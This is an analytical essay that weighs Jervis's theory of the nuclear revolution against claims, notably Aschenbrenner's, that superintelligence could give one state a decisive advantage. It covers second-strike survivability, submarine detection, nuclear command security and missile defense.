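# Does Jervis's theory of the nuclear revolution apply to AGI, or would superintelligence give a decisive advantage?

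## What did Jervis argue about nuclear weapons, and who disputes it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead is large enough to let it impose its will on all its rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead in superintelligence would be decisive even against a nuclear-armed rival. His claim conflicts with the theory of the nuclear revolution, whose fullest statement is *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) by the political scientist Robert Jervis. Jervis held that once two states can each destroy the other even after absorbing an attack, military superiority is of little use to either. He died in 2021 and did not write about AGI. Whether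 his argument would still hold if one side had superintelligence depends on its assumptions, which nuclear strategists disputed well before AGI came into the discussion.

### From second strike to useless superiority

Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the American military's chief purpose had been to win wars but would from then on be to avert them. Jervis applied this idea to a dispute over American policy in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979). Supporters of "assured destruction" thought the United States needed only to be certain it could destroy Soviet cities, even after a Soviet first strike. Supporters of "flexible response" wanted nuclear options for a wide range of smaller contingencies. Jervis largely defended assured destruction and thought the other camp had misunderstood how nuclear deterrence works.

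Jervis starts from second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. Austin Long, a nuclear policy adviser to the US Joint Staff, stresses that a state can own nuclear weapons without having this capability. He makes the point in Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*, in which four scholars and Jervis revisit the book after thirty years. When both sides have a second strike, they are mutually vulnerable, a condition also called mutual assured destruction (MAD). Jervis insisted that MAD is "a fact, not a policy", meaning that two governments can be in it regardless of which targets they choose in their war plans.

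Jervis argued that mutual vulnerability means nobody can win an all-out nuclear war, in the sense of ending up better off than by giving way. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he pointed out that Britain and France came out of the Second World War worse off than they went in, but better off than if they had given way to Hitler, so fighting made sense for them. An all-out nuclear war would leave a country worse off than giving way. American officials often compared the United States with its enemy instead. A secret White House memorandum of 1972 defined sufficient forces as those that would bring the United States out of a nuclear war in discernibly better shape than the Soviet Union. Jervis called this way of thinking apolitical, since a country can finish ahead of its enemy and still regret having fought.

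Jervis argued that nuclear superiority is of no use when neither side can win, because the risk of war restrains both sides, whichever has more warheads. A threat to start an all-out war over West Berlin is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. But a government does not need to make that threat. Jervis took from the economist Thomas Schelling the point that any serious clash might escalate against everyone's wishes, and between nuclear powers it might do so within days or hours, leaving no long war of attrition in which to negotiate. When President Kennedy heard during the Cuban missile crisis that an American U-2 spy plane had strayed over Russia, he remarked that "there is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word." In a line from his book that Kirkus Reviews quoted in 1989, Jervis wrote that restraint comes from "the prospect of fighting the war rather than the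 possibility of losing it."

One worry is what Glenn Snyder had called the stability-instability paradox. If both sides feel safe from all-out nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight a conventional one. Jervis accepted the logic but argued that the chance of escalation never falls to zero, so every fight between such states carries some nuclear risk. Charles Glaser, a specialist in nuclear strategy who broadly agrees with Jervis, thinks Jervis took this argument a bit too far and undervalued conventional forces.

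### What he expected, and what leaders did

On page 45 of the book, Jervis set out what to expect if nuclear weapons have the influence he attributes to them. The superpowers will be at peace, and crises will be rare. Neither side will be keen to push a bargaining advantage to its limit, and the status quo will be fairly easy to maintain. The outcome of a dispute will depend only loosely on which side has the stronger nuclear or conventional forces.

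By 1988 Jervis could point to more than four decades without a war between the major powers, and more than 25 years without a severe superpower crisis, unless one counted 1973. John Mueller accepted this record but disputed that nuclear weapons explained it. He thought modern societies, with the memory of two world wars, would have kept the peace anyway. Mueller wrote that a jump from the fiftieth floor is scarier than one from the fifth, but that hardly anyone content with life would try either. Jervis answered that most people in the defeated Axis countries survived and many later prospered, which nobody could promise after a nuclear war. He also acknowledged that war could still come through accident, loss of control or irrationality, and that a state that found the status quo intolerable might challenge it despite terrible odds.

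How governments armed themselves is harder to reconcile with the theory. If they had believed it, they should have been content with modest retaliatory forces. Instead, as Nina Tannenwald recounts in Gavin's roundtable, Nixon believed in the advantages of superiority, Reagan pursued a missile shield, and George W. Bush abandoned the treaty limiting missile defenses in 2002. Jervis called this "conventionalization," meaning thinking about nuclear weapons with the intellectual tools of the prenuclear era.

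That diagnosis is a little convenient, because it treats almost any contrary behavior as somebody's mistake. Jervis came close to admitting this in his reply to the roundtable, where he acknowledged a tension between describing what states do and prescribing what they should do. He said he had played down leaders' rejection of the theory because dwelling on it would have weakened his case against American policy. He also conceded that the wish to escape MAD had been stronger than he realized. A president who might have to fight a nuclear war felt a duty to bring the country through it as well as possible, so presidents found it harder than theorists did to dismiss superiority as pointless.

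### Wrestling matches and auctions

Schelling supplied another piece of the theory in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He thought nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army, rather than because of the huge increase in destructive power that people usually emphasize.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon works out the consequences of the nuclear revolution and argues that AGI is unlikely to undo them. His example is North Korea. South Korea has roughly twice as many people, the United States about 14 times as many and China about 50 times as many, and the North's economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been basically helpless against a determined major power unless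 another one protected it. Now its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and having thousands more warheads has not noticeably helped the United States make the Kim regime stop building its own.

Fearon compares prenuclear conflict to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the result. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which states bid by running a higher risk of escalation or, at worst, by limited nuclear use. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the stakes matters at least as much as who has the better army. This does not guarantee peace, because the more both sides care about a place like Taiwan or Kashmir, the higher the bidding can go.

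### The conditions

All of this depends on each state being able to retaliate after a disarming first strike, an attack meant to destroy or disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons before it can use them. Enough weapons must survive, along with enough of the command system to launch them, and those weapons must then get through any defenses the attacker has and reach their targets. Both governments must also believe that retaliation would work, because a leader who wrongly thinks a first strike would succeed might launch one.

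States protect their nuclear weapons in several ways. They put some land-based missiles in hardened silos, which are easy to find but hard to destroy. They hide other missiles on submarines or mobile launchers, which are easy to destroy if an attacker can locate them. They can also disperse bombers or keep them in the air. The United States uses silos, submarines and bombers, a combination called the triad, so that an attacker must overcome several different defenses at once.

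Glaser explains why this contest has favored the defender. Nuclear weapons are cheap for a rich state, and each superpower deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads during the Cold War. Retaliation can bring down a society by hitting only tens to a few hundred cities, industrial centers and other hubs. To prevent that, an attacker has to destroy an extraordinarily high share of the defender's force. Jervis also wrote that a defense able to protect society was impossible "in this century if not forever," and Glaser observes that it matters a good deal whether that limit is temporary or permanent.

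### Can the weapons still hide?

As early as 1959, Albert Wohlstetter warned in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence was not automatic and had stringent requirements. The leading modern critics are Lieber and Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2021). Their technical argument, summarized in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), is that more accurate weapons are increasingly able to destroy hardened silos, and better sensors are increasingly able to find concealed forces.

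According to Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a paper for a 2023 symposium, two warheads from an American Minuteman III missile had roughly a 79 percent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96 percent chance now. Against 200 silos, those odds would have left about 42 intact in 1985 and would leave about 8 today. Eight missiles could still ruin a country. But attackers could once send at most two warheads at each silo because one might destroy the next, and Press argues that better accuracy now permits three or more. The Belfer brief puts the chance for a single submarine-launched warhead at about 90 percent, up from 9 percent in 1985. With three of those per silo, an average of 0.2 of the 200 silos would survive. This calculation overstates the attacker's likely success because it assumes that misses have no common cause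 and that the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive.

Greater accuracy would also reduce the number of civilians killed in a first strike. The destructive radius of a warhead grows with the cube root of its yield, so an attacker who halves the miss distance can destroy the same target with an eighth of the yield. Smaller warheads that explode in the air produce little or no fallout, and Press expects conventional weapons to destroy some of the targets, which might make a leader less reluctant to strike.

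Sensors matter more against mobile forces. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraqi mobile missiles. Militaries hunting such missiles have since gained better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and software that picks out moving targets from background noise. Missile defenses might then "mop up" the few weapons an attack missed. Lieber and Press still expect powerful states to keep forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, though with more effort, and weaker states to struggle to do so.

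The history of submarine hunting gives their argument some support. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green (2015) documented how the United States used seabed listening arrays, towed sonar and intercepted signals to track Soviet missile submarines, and how it developed ways to hunt mobile missiles on land. According to Lieber and Press, the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine in some periods of the Cold War. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised Long and Green's research but predicted that skeptics would object to how often its claims about capability rely on words like "likely" and "could have". But Soviet missile submarines also periodically reached the Atlantic and Pacific undetected, as the Submarine Force Museum records, and American efforts suffered a setback in 1972, when the Soviets sent to sea a new class whose missiles could fly 4,210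 nautical miles. Stefanick (2025) expects ways of protecting missile submarines to improve faster than ways of finding them, and thinks these submarines will remain reliable for 20 years and beyond.

The Soviets' doubts about their ability to retaliate are perhaps the most damaging evidence against Jervis. Long cites a 1980s memorandum by a senior adviser to the Soviet defense ministry, which estimated that the country's land-based missile forces could hit 80 targets in retaliation when 200 were required. After Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, Soviet officers also worried about who had the authority to order a launch. Long concludes that MAD can fade after two states have reached it. Yet hitting 80 targets falls within Glaser's range for bringing down a society. The memorandum is better evidence that Moscow had lost confidence than that Washington could have attacked without suffering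 devastating retaliation.

In his reply, Jervis conceded that he had been wrong to consider Soviet submarines clearly invulnerable, that he had paid too little attention to technology, and that the Soviets had more reason to fear a disarming strike than he had understood. But he kept his political conclusion. He argued that American planners could not safely assume their own sensors and weapons would work as hoped while Soviet ones failed, and that in crises leaders on both sides still acted as though all-out war would be an unimaginable disaster.

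### Is superiority worth having?

Brendan Green, Long's co-author, asked in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) why the superpowers continued the arms race if all they needed was the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. He answered that the nuclear balance was "more delicate, and its meaning more fluid" than Jervis's theory allows. On this reading, the superpowers kept competing partly because they had real chances to gain an advantage and partly because they failed to think clearly.

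Kroenig (2018) challenges Jervis more directly in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy*, arguing that nuclear advantages beyond a secure second strike reduce the damage a state expects to suffer in a nuclear war. A state that expects less damage can run more risk, which gives it more resolve in a crisis and more leverage over its opponent. In the terms of Fearon's auction, superiority lets a state bid higher. Jervis replied that Kroenig's measures of the nuclear balance were too crude to be useful, and that some of the confrontations Kroenig examined were too far below the nuclear threshold to be relevant. He allowed that a belief in American superiority might have emboldened the Reagan administration to provoke the Soviet Union militarily, but said a proper answer would have to wait for documents that were still secret.

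Scholars now have the same disagreement about China. Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, urged the United States not to try to preserve its ability to limit damage by destroying Chinese nuclear forces. They judged the effort technologically infeasible and thought it would add nothing to deterrence while raising tensions and the risk of escalation in a crisis. Green and Long replied that such a capability is far more technically plausible in a long arms race than Glaser and Fetter allow, and that it could make a vital contribution to American strategy.

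In Gavin's roundtable, Glaser also disputes Lieber and Press's expectation that states will exploit any technology that might break the nuclear stalemate. He argues that a rational state could compete to protect its own ability to retaliate without trying to undermine its rival's, particularly if it would remain highly vulnerable either way. He also thinks most of Jervis's predictions would hold between states that are in MAD today but unsure how long it will last, though he allows for an exception on arms racing.

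## Why might superintelligence give one state a decisive advantage?

The gains in accuracy that Press describes took about four decades. People who expect superintelligence to be decisive think it could produce more progress than that in a few years, and that only the first state to build it would benefit initially. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea of a decisive strategic advantage prominent in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought that whether anyone gets one depends on how long the leading project takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and on how far behind the next project is. If this takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably advance together.

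### Aschenbrenner's five steps

Aschenbrenner applied this idea to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. His argument has five steps:

1. AI takes over AI research. A leading lab could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, who would compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less and so produce superintelligence.
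2. Superintelligence speeds up weapons research in the same way. Military technology advances by a century in less than a decade.
3. Robots take over physical labor. The economy grows by tens of percent a year, and factories turn out millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.
4. The leading state dominates. Within years, armed forces without superintelligence cannot compete with those that have it.
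5. The advantage holds "even against nuclear deterrents." Better sensors find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones sabotage nuclear forces, and interceptors stop any missiles that remain.

The fifth step could be false even if the first four are true. A state might be decades ahead in every conventional weapon and still not dare to attack a rival whose nuclear-armed submarines it cannot find. Aschenbrenner supports the fifth step with little more than a short list of possible methods, and says only that it "seems likely."

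He treats the first step much more carefully, in the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*. He thinks the main bottleneck is computing power for experiments, so he expects a million times more research effort to make progress only about ten times faster. He also concedes that the last parts of a researcher's job may be hard to automate. In his slower timetable, AI research runs at 1.5 to 2 times its earlier speed in 2026–27, at least 3 times in 2027–28 and at least 10 times in 2028–29. Robotics might add a few years of delay. He discusses weapons more briefly. He grants that nobody knows the limits of science and that many frictions could slow things down, but answers that a decisive advantage would not require godlike inventions.

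### The Gulf War analogy

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and it roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops, tanks and artillery. But he puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. The coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights with a longer range at night and in dust storms, none of which was miraculous. By Aschenbrenner's figures, it won the ground war in 100 hours with 292 troops killed and 31 tanks lost, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 killed and lost over 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

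The war is good evidence that a lead of a couple of decades can settle a conventional campaign, at least against a weak opponent. The political scientist Alex Weisiger expects a smaller gain against an advanced military. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, cites the later American invasion of Iraq to show what happens to armies unprepared for modern battle.

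The larger problem is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so once it lost its army it could not devastate the winners' cities. A nuclear-armed Iraq could have lost the same battles and kept that ability, and Jervis's theory depends on this difference. The coalition also did badly when it tried something like Aschenbrenner's fifth step by hunting Iraq's mobile missiles.

His other examples have the same weakness. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which, by his account, defenders intercepted "99%" of 300 missiles. That is a very good result against conventional warheads, but if the missiles had been nuclear, three would still have arrived. He also cites Cortés, who conquered the Aztec empire with about 500 Spaniards, but the Aztecs had no means of destroying Spain.

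### What a lead is worth

A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal rate. If a state reaches that speed two years before its rival, it makes ten years of ordinary progress each year while the rival makes one. Its lead therefore grows from two years to about 11 after the first year and 20 after the second, which is the low end of Aschenbrenner's figure for the Gulf War. The lead stays at 20 years even if the rival then advances at the same speed.

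The best public evidence on the American lead over China comes from comparing released models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks at models whose weights anyone can download, the best of which are Chinese. On December 3, 2026, the strongest of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier.

The gap seems to be longer in hacking, one of the abilities Aschenbrenner thinks could disable a rival's forces. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, gives that estimate for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that two other Chinese models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models through most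 of 2025.

| Lead over the rival | Worth at twice the normal rate | Worth at ten times | Speed needed for a 20-year advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years | 80 times normal |
| 7 months | 14 months | about 6 years | about 34 times normal |
| 2 years | 4 years | 20 years | 10 times normal |

Even at ten times the normal rate, gaps of the present size fall well short of the coalition's lead over Iraq. But these may not be the gaps that matter. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a government seeking a military advantage would have good reason to keep its best model secret. The lead could also grow. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. If computing power is the main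 bottleneck on automated research, as Aschenbrenner believes, that imbalance will matter more as AI does more of the research. But he also warned that China could steal the key algorithms, or the models themselves, and wipe out the lead.

AI already speeds up AI research, but by far less than ten times. The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying research at the AI company Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic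 in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

A doubling in late 2026 is at the top of the range Aschenbrenner gave for 2026–27, so his timetable has held up fairly well. Some forecasters now expect the later stages soon. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI systems that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world will probably arrive in 2027. All of this is much more relevant to Aschenbrenner's first step than to his second, because improving a model on tasks with clear answers is very different from designing, building and fielding a weapon.

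Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is fast enough, because the leader might have AI far beyond human level while its rivals' AI is still roughly human-level. The leader would then have no time to build a new industry, so it would have to rely on hacking, smaller drone swarms or engineered pathogens.

### From ideas to forces

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that a state could quickly turn even brilliant military ideas into forces. If an AI worked out how to make drone swarms extraordinarily effective, someone would still have to build the factories and set up production, and then an armed service would have to reorganize itself around the new weapon. Each stage involves thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and know things that others do not. Fearon suspects that the biggest military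 gains may go to whichever country uses AGI to make its defense industry far more efficient, and that doing so depends more on the quality of its government and society than on its AI.

Opponents also adapt. Weisiger points to Ukraine, where both sides responded to drones with jamming and simple netting. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target. An army built around AGI would therefore need constant replacements, and the rate of resupply would limit what it could do.

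A disarming strike is also difficult because nobody can rehearse it. Operators of an air traffic system can learn from running it every day, but an attack on all of a rival's nuclear forces would happen once. Fearon argues that it would involve so many thousands of uncertain steps that even AGI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of success, all of them would succeed only about 37 percent of the time. Planners could add backups, but they would still have to guess which parts might fail together.

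Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence would itself remove many of these obstacles. He expects automated researchers to solve robotics, robots to run the factories, and military competition to force governments to drop rules that slow production. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about factories, and it may partly answer the one about organizations, since robots have no careers to protect, but it doesn't address testing. He also allows that robotics might take a few years to catch up. That weakens his argument, because a rival two years behind could have its own superintelligence before the leader has fielded its new weapons. The leader would still be ahead, but the rival could use its own system to look for countermeasures.

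Rapid change could also hurt the defender. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that accelerated change would leave no time for extended deliberation. A government that normally takes ten years to replace a submarine might have to protect its nuclear forces within a year.

### Control over a nuclear state

Even a vastly richer country might not be able to control a nuclear-armed one, as Fearon's example of North Korea suggests. Wealth used to bring security because it paid for larger and better armies, but the United States, China and South Korea cannot safely invade North Korea despite being far richer. Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about keeping power than any of them cares about removing him, which matters a great deal when each side is testing how much risk of nuclear war the other will accept. Fearon concludes that a country made enormously rich by AGI would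 still gain little ability to take territory from a nuclear-armed adversary.

Economic growth could pay for the means to disarm a nuclear-armed adversary. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. The example of North Korea does not refute this, because it depends on the country's weapons being able to survive an attack, and Aschenbrenner expects them to lose that ability.

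But the reply holds only if growth is very fast or the lead is long. Aschenbrenner suggests growth could reach 30 percent a year or more. At 30 percent, the leader's economy would grow by about 70 percent in two years. The United States has had a far greater economic advantage over North Korea for as long as North Korea has had nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner also thinks several doublings a year are quite possible, and two doublings a year would multiply output by 16 in two years. That could change the military balance, provided the money could buy something that worked against hidden weapons.

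A state could gain a great deal without being able to disarm its rival. Fearon accepts that the first country to exploit AGI on the battlefield might seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital. He mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could help the attacker. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) make a similar point about proxy wars. They argue that if the United States lost the AGI race, it probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. In their view, it would lose the power to police the world but could still defend its own territory.

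Goldstein and Salib think that whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence matters more than any other question, including who builds AGI first. They expect that the winner of the race will not rule the world if deterrence survives. If it fails, they expect the first country with AGI to become the only one with usable nuclear weapons, able to demand tribute or annex large parts of the globe. Weisiger doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would bring that much control, since nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib think Aschenbrenner could be right that AGI would nullify deterrence, but they consider it far from obvious, partly because nuclear weapons are simple machines.

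## Could a nuclear state still retaliate against a rival with superintelligence?

In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways a state could escape nuclear retaliation. It could destroy its rival's whole arsenal, disable the command and communications network the rival would use to order a launch, or intercept whatever the rival launched. They expect AI to help with all three, but think deterrence will probably survive unless AI advances too fast for the other side to respond.

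### Finding the weapons

Missile submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar and distorts sound, and Winter-Levy notes that modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might find them by combining faint evidence from sonar, detectors that sense how a steel hull disturbs the magnetic field, and satellite radar that picks up surface wakes. Mobile launchers look easier to find. The United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can go through, and AI is good at spotting a known type of truck in a mass of pictures. AI doesn't have to give an exact position. In most unclassified models of an attack on mobile launchers, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so if AI shrinks that area, the attacker needs fewer warheads.

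Many countermeasures are cheap. Lalwani mentions netting over roads and decoy vehicles, and Winter-Levy adds that launchers could drive faster. A navy can play recordings of a submarine to confuse its pursuers. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters. Fearon's chapter for Kreps and colleagues credits this idea to his co-author Andrew Lim.

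An attacker can respond by training AI to tell decoys from real targets. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, expects the deceivers to win. Karadeniz (2025), reviewing Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes his idea of "fog-of-war machines," which use AI to fake signals and images and to fool an enemy's AI. Geist thinks the techniques that might find a submarine are also the best tools for hiding one. That would help a defender whose AI is about as good as the attacker's. A defender with much worse AI could still put up netting, but might struggle to fake a submarine convincingly.

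### Are some searches too hard for any computer?

According to Fearon, Geist also makes the stronger claim that, because of results in theoretical computer science, no AI, however good, could combine sensor data well enough to find all the weapons a disarming strike would have to destroy.

Such an argument has to assume that certain problems are hard. Fearon does not say which assumption Geist uses, but the most likely one is that P does not equal NP, which means that for some problems a computer can check a proposed answer quickly but cannot find one quickly. Here "quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Combining sensor data involves working out which detections come from the same object. With three or more sensors, finding the best overall match is NP-hard, so no method can do it quickly in every case unless P equals NP.

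A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with its size. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Any version of Geist's argument that depended on this hypothesis has lost its support, but a version that needs only P not to equal NP is unaffected, because that question remains open. The refutation also doesn't make hard problems easy. A method that took 2 to the power of the square root of *n* steps for *n* variables would be far faster than an exponential one, but it would still need about 10<sup>30</sup> steps for 10,000 variables.

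Even so, these complexity results give little assurance that submarines would be safe. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that complexity theory mainly concerns methods that solve every possible case of a problem, while an attacker has to solve only one case well enough. The same objection applies to *Missile Defense is NP-Complete*, which cites a 1986 proof about allocating weapons to targets, because a defense can work with a good allocation even if it isn't the best one. Winter-Levy was also unsure he would go as far as Geist.

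Missing information is a better reason for doubt. If no sensor has picked up a submarine, or a decoy gives off exactly the same signals as the real thing, more computing power won't help. Fearon adds that a commander can make choices by flipping coins, which no AI could predict without information it doesn't have. He also cites *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), in which Geist and Alvin Moon discuss limits from physics as well as from complexity. But better sensors can supply some of the missing information, and a good enough sensor could still detect a submarine whose captain chose its course at random.

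### Blocking the order to launch

According to Lalwani, the American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars and command posts. Some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy therefore considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and the hardest to assess.

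Fearon proposes isolating these systems from outside networks much more rigorously, a practice called air-gapping. He also points out that a cyberattack would disable communications only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Winter-Levy agrees that a cyberattack might mainly give the attacker time to hunt for the weapons. The attacker could not safely test its malware on the real network, because an intrusion might look like the start of a nuclear attack. Losing contact with headquarters might not prevent retaliation anyway. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leadership was gone.

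Nuclear forces also need some radio links, and Fearon suggests protecting these with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. AI has raised doubts about the encryption. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, that breakthroughs in codebreaking could lead to faked messages and escalation. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, cuts the attacker's work from 2<sup>128</sup> steps to 2<sup>64</sup>. Signatures prove who sent a message, so a similar weakness in a command link could let an attacker forge orders. Nobody had deployed HAWK, however. In December 2026 the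 two companies said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they had restricted access to their findings. The companies say the weaknesses they have found pose no immediate threat to the public.

Random single-use codes are unaffected because they don't rely on a hard mathematical problem. If headquarters and a submarine hold the same secret list of random ten-digit codes, an attacker has a one in ten billion chance of guessing the next one, even after seeing every earlier code. A random key can also keep a message secret if it is as long as the message and never reused, because the intercepted text could then equally stand for any message of that length. An enemy could still steal the codes or jam the signal. Jamming is probably the greater worry for retaliation, because an attacker can block an order without being able to read it.

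### Intercepting the missiles

A missile defense has less than 30 minutes to detect, track and hit warheads traveling at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy says American officials are discussing a system that might cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, predict their paths and design lighter interceptors. But it would need reliable data on a rival's decoys, and the rival could manipulate its missile tests to make that data misleading.

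The nuclear state could also evade the defense. Fearon mentions hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, nuclear devices smuggled into the attacker's country in advance, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing. These options would make even a perfect missile shield unreliable protection, but most would have to be ready before the attack. A state that discovered late that its missiles no longer worked would have little time to build an alternative.

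Fearon anticipates the reply that AI would detect the smuggling too. He compares such debates to Calvinball, the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If superintelligence can do anything that physics allows, he argues, there is no limit to the threats one can imagine and no way to plan against them. He admits that he doesn't know what anyone could do about an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems. The complaint is fair, though Fearon also allows the defender some unspecified inventions when he writes that he would be surprised if there were no clever ways to make command links impenetrable.

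### Pimpale's combined attack

Most of this complaint does not apply to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), by Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. Its argument relies mainly on known technologies that are too expensive to deploy at the necessary scale, such as radar satellites, underwater drones and interceptors in space. Pimpale thinks AI could make them cheap by automating most of the design and engineering.

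Fearon says AGI would have to make possible either a successful disarming strike or a nearly perfect defense. Pimpale describes an attacker that combines imperfect versions of both. It strikes in peacetime, when most missile submarines are in port and mobile launchers are in their garrisons, and uses interceptors to stop the missiles that survive. Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, calls today's defenses grossly inadequate. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 percent chance of a hit. Firing three at each missile would stop about 91 percent if misses were independent, but 44 interceptors are enough for only 14 missiles. He imagines a defense with thousands of cheap ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space.

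The cost argument is weaker than it looks. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile that takes a $10 million interceptor to stop, and supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000. That is a hundredfold reduction, but he forecasts a tenfold one for military hardware. An interceptor would then cost as much as the missile, and firing three at each missile would cost three times as much. He also cites accounts from two rocket companies, in which research and administration make up roughly half to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the savings would have to come from manufacturing and components. Pimpale expects some savings there too, since a satellite part that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

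Some of Pimpale's assumptions about AI were out of date by late 2026. In the longer essay, he describes AI that can reliably do one-hour software tasks, expects it to handle tasks of several days in the early 2030s, and reports that most analyses find it lacking in creativity. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. On creativity, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) presents a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, whose core algorithm an internal model found without human input. Pimpale's doubts about AI's visual ability have held up better. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues found that visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers AI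 models gave to questions that are easy for people.

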